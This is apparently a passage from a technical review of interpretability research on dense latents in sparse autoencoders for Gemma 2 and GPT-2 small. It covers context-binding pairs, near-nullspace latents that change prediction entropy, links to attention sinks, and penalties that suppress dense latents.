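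Context-binding latents are the hardest class to interpret. They stay active over long stretches of text, and which latent in a pair is active often changes with the topic. To test whether they affect what the model writes, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts of at least 400 tokens. They removed the pair's direction at the last token and added one of the two latents at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. Another language model judged whether the continuation was closer to the passages where one latent had been active or to the passages where the other had been.

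For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of verdict changes went in the intended direction. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it used passages from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when it used passages from other texts. The researchers take this as a sign that a latent's meaning depends on the text.

A latent with a fixed but abstract meaning could produce the same result. If one latent stood for the main subject and the other for supporting detail, the judge could not match a continuation about casinos with passages about healthcare. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A pair also has only one direction, so it can hold only one number per token, which is too little to specify both the topic and which side of it is active. If these pairs bind to topics, they probably switch between topics that the rest of the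 vector identifies. They would then be fixed vectors in variable amounts, with the variable content elsewhere.

All six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents.

### How a near-nullspace pair changes the model's confidence

After the last layer, a language model normalizes each token's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. Some directions in the vector hardly affect these scores. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues use the ten that affect them least as a near-nullspace. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents have an encoder direction with more than 0.2 of its length in this space, compared with about 0.07 for a random direction in the model's 2,304 channels. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents at the layer.

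A direction that barely affects the scores can still affect the model's confidence through normalization. Write the final vector as $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{n}$ is the part in the near-nullspace and $\mathbf{c}$ is the rest. With the normalization gain folded into token $v$'s unembedding vector $\mathbf{w}_v$, its score is roughly

$$z_v \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{c}\|^2+\|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

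A longer $\mathbf{n}$ shrinks every score by the same factor, which makes the prediction less certain. Suppose two next tokens are possible and their scores differ by 4 when $\mathbf{n}$ is zero. If $\mathbf{n}$ is as long as $\mathbf{c}$, the difference falls to 2.83. The favored token's probability drops from 98.2% to 94.4%, and the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.13 to 0.31 bits. A massive activation shrinks the other channels of its own token in the same way, but more strongly.

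To test whether Gemma 2 2B uses this mechanism, the researchers took the latents with more than 0.3 of their encoder direction's length in the near-nullspace. They replaced the model's activity along each latent's direction, one latent at a time, with the constant value in the SAE's decoder bias. They then compared the change in the entropy of the model's predictions with the change for 50 random latents. Removing latent 14325's signal had by far the largest effect and lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the normalization denominator at its original value. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, 13748, correlated strongly with the entropy.

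Because the edit comes after the last layer, it can change the scores only directly or through the final normalization. Freezing the normalization's denominator therefore isolates the direct effect. Some direct effect is unsurprising, since a direction with 0.3 of its length in the near-nullspace has 91% of its squared length outside it.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the signal's average from the effect of its variation. If the bias value is smaller than the average, replacing the signal with the bias value shortens the vector and lowers the entropy even if the variation has no function. Replacing the signal with its average would avoid this problem. However, the correlation with entropy suggests that the variation matters, so this pair is unlikely to be only a constant.

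### Do any dense latents track attention sinks?

Some near-nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues think these latents may track the attention sink, because *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) linked the sink to directions that barely affect next-token scores.

Cancedda studied LLaMA2 models and called the 5% of directions with the least effect on the scores "dark" (256 of 5,120 in LLaMA2-13B). The feed-forward block in the fourth layer writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector into the start token. When Cancedda filtered this block's output, the model's loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through.

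To test which tokens' dark signals matter, Cancedda replaced the filtered part of each vector with the corresponding part from a different text at the same position, instead of deleting it. The start token's vector is the same in every text, so the swap changed only the other tokens. Restoring the dark directions no longer brought a sudden improvement. When Cancedda filtered only the start token, the sudden improvement returned. So the dark directions matter mainly for what they contain at the start token.

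Other directions seem less important if the sink stays intact. Cancedda kept the dark directions but removed another 25% of all directions after a middle layer, and the loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74. That still raises perplexity by about 31%, so the removed directions carried useful information.

These results support a link between the sink and the dark directions, but not between the sink and dense latents. The dark vector is on the start token, so a latent that represented only that vector would be active on one token per text. Cancedda also found other tokens with large dark components that received attention from many later tokens. They made up only 3% of cases, counting each token once per layer, which is still too few for a dense latent. In addition, Gemma Scope's training data leave out the start token.

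Sun, Stolfo and colleagues looked for near-nullspace latents after layer 25, where no attention heads remain to use the signal, so these latents are even less likely to help the sink work. A trace of the sink could still be present there, perhaps carried from the sink's value vector by heads in earlier layers, but it could no longer attract attention.

One dense latent is clearly connected to the first token. In Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 small, the third-densest latent always has an activation of around 14.7 at the first position, and much smaller activations on many later tokens. It is active on about 30% of all tokens, but the texts were 64 tokens long, so only 1.6% of tokens are in the first position. About 95% of the tokens that activate the latent must therefore be at later positions.

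Gao and colleagues think these small activations are interference, caused by ordinary vectors happening to overlap slightly with the first token's direction. If so, a sparse signal produces a dense latent by accident. Sink heads might also add some of that direction to later tokens. One could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the small activations vary with each token's attention to the first token, and whether they disappear when the first token's value vectors are set to zero. The same test would work for the near-nullspace latents in Gemma.

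### How sparsity settings affect density

The settings of an SAE can force it to learn dense latents. If $k$ of its $n$ latents are active on each token, their average density, the fraction of tokens on which a latent is active, is $k/n$. Gao and colleagues trained one SAE with $k=512$ and $n=2{,}048$, so its average density was 25%. With 100 active latents out of 16,384, the average would be only 0.6%, so dense latents in an SAE like that need another explanation.

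Dense latents can also reflect the SAE's settings more than the model when $k$ approaches the number of channels, because the SAE can then reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens. Gao and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small, which has 768 channels. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear at $k=256$ and were much clearer at $k=512$, where the latents were noticeably less interpretable and removing one changed the scores of many next tokens instead of a few.

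A larger penalty can also make a latent stop being dense even if the signal stays the same. If the signal is normally distributed around zero and the SAE minimizes $(x-f)^2 + 2\lambda f$ for positive values, the best activation is $f = x-\lambda$ when $x$ exceeds $\lambda$ and zero otherwise. When $\lambda$ is 0.5 standard deviations, each latent in the pair is active on 31% of tokens. When $\lambda$ is 1.5 standard deviations, each is active on only 7%, which is below the 10% cutoff for dense latents. The cutoff therefore does not mark a boundary in the model itself.

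### Penalizing dense latents

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to suppress dense latents in JumpReLU SAEs. They pointed out that a penalty on the number of active latents controls only the average density. For example, two latents active on 1% and 39% of tokens receive the same penalty as two active on 20% each. An SAE can therefore keep a dense latent that improves reconstruction, as long as other latents are active less often.

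Their method adds a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's density. Up to a constant factor, a latent that is active on a share $p$ of tokens adds

$$p + \frac{p^2}{p_0}$$

to the penalty, where $p_0$ sets the density at which the squared term takes over. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most dense latents and left the densities of the others almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same number of active latents, but still compared well with TopK SAEs.

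The penalty's effect on interpretability was less clear. The researchers had a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict its activations. The penalty made no clear difference when they weighted every latent equally, but when they weighted latents by how often they were active, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones. The researchers did not test whether the new latents were more useful for steering a model or classifying text.

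The researchers point out that a high score could also come from splitting a dense latent into several sparser ones that are no easier to understand. Splitting lowers the penalty. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent active on 40% of tokens adds 2.0 to the penalty, while eight latents that divide the same tokens among them, each active on 5%, add 0.6. Under a penalty on the number of active latents alone, both versions would add 0.4.

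A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense latents might be basis directions of a real dense subspace. If so, splitting them could improve the interpretability score while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. One of the researchers replied that this was plausible and that they were offering the penalty as an idea for others to build on. The subspace-removal experiment strengthens the objection because it shows that the activations contain something for the split latents to reconstruct.

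Penalizing the sum of activations instead of their number might have a similar effect. In a discussion of *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, one of the developers guessed that this penalty would remove dense latents, but had not checked. The penalty also gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Dorrell's proof uses this kind of penalty and still predicts opposite pairs for dense signals, so any reduction would probably come from shrinking small activations to zero.

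### Dense signals can be simple

A dense signal can have a very short description. Every token has a position, so a model that tracks position needs a signal at every token. An SAE may represent this signal with several dense latents, but a direction and a formula for how its strength changes with position would describe it completely. The subspace-removal experiment cannot rule out such a description, because a new SAE would not learn these latents whether their signal was simple or complicated.

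One could test this by averaging the activation vectors at each position over many texts, then subtracting each position's average from the tokens there before training an SAE. Latents that depend only on position should then disappear, while those that also carry other information should remain. The current evidence doesn't show how many would remain. The cutoff for position latents was a rank correlation of 0.4, so position may account for as little as 16% of the variation in a latent's ranks.

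Similar tests are possible for other classes. Subtracting the average vector for each vocabulary entry would show how much of a meaningful-word latent depends only on the current token. The entropy pair might turn out to be mostly a function of the model's uncertainty. Researchers do not yet know which variable to subtract for the context-binding pairs, or for the more than half of dense latents that fit no class.
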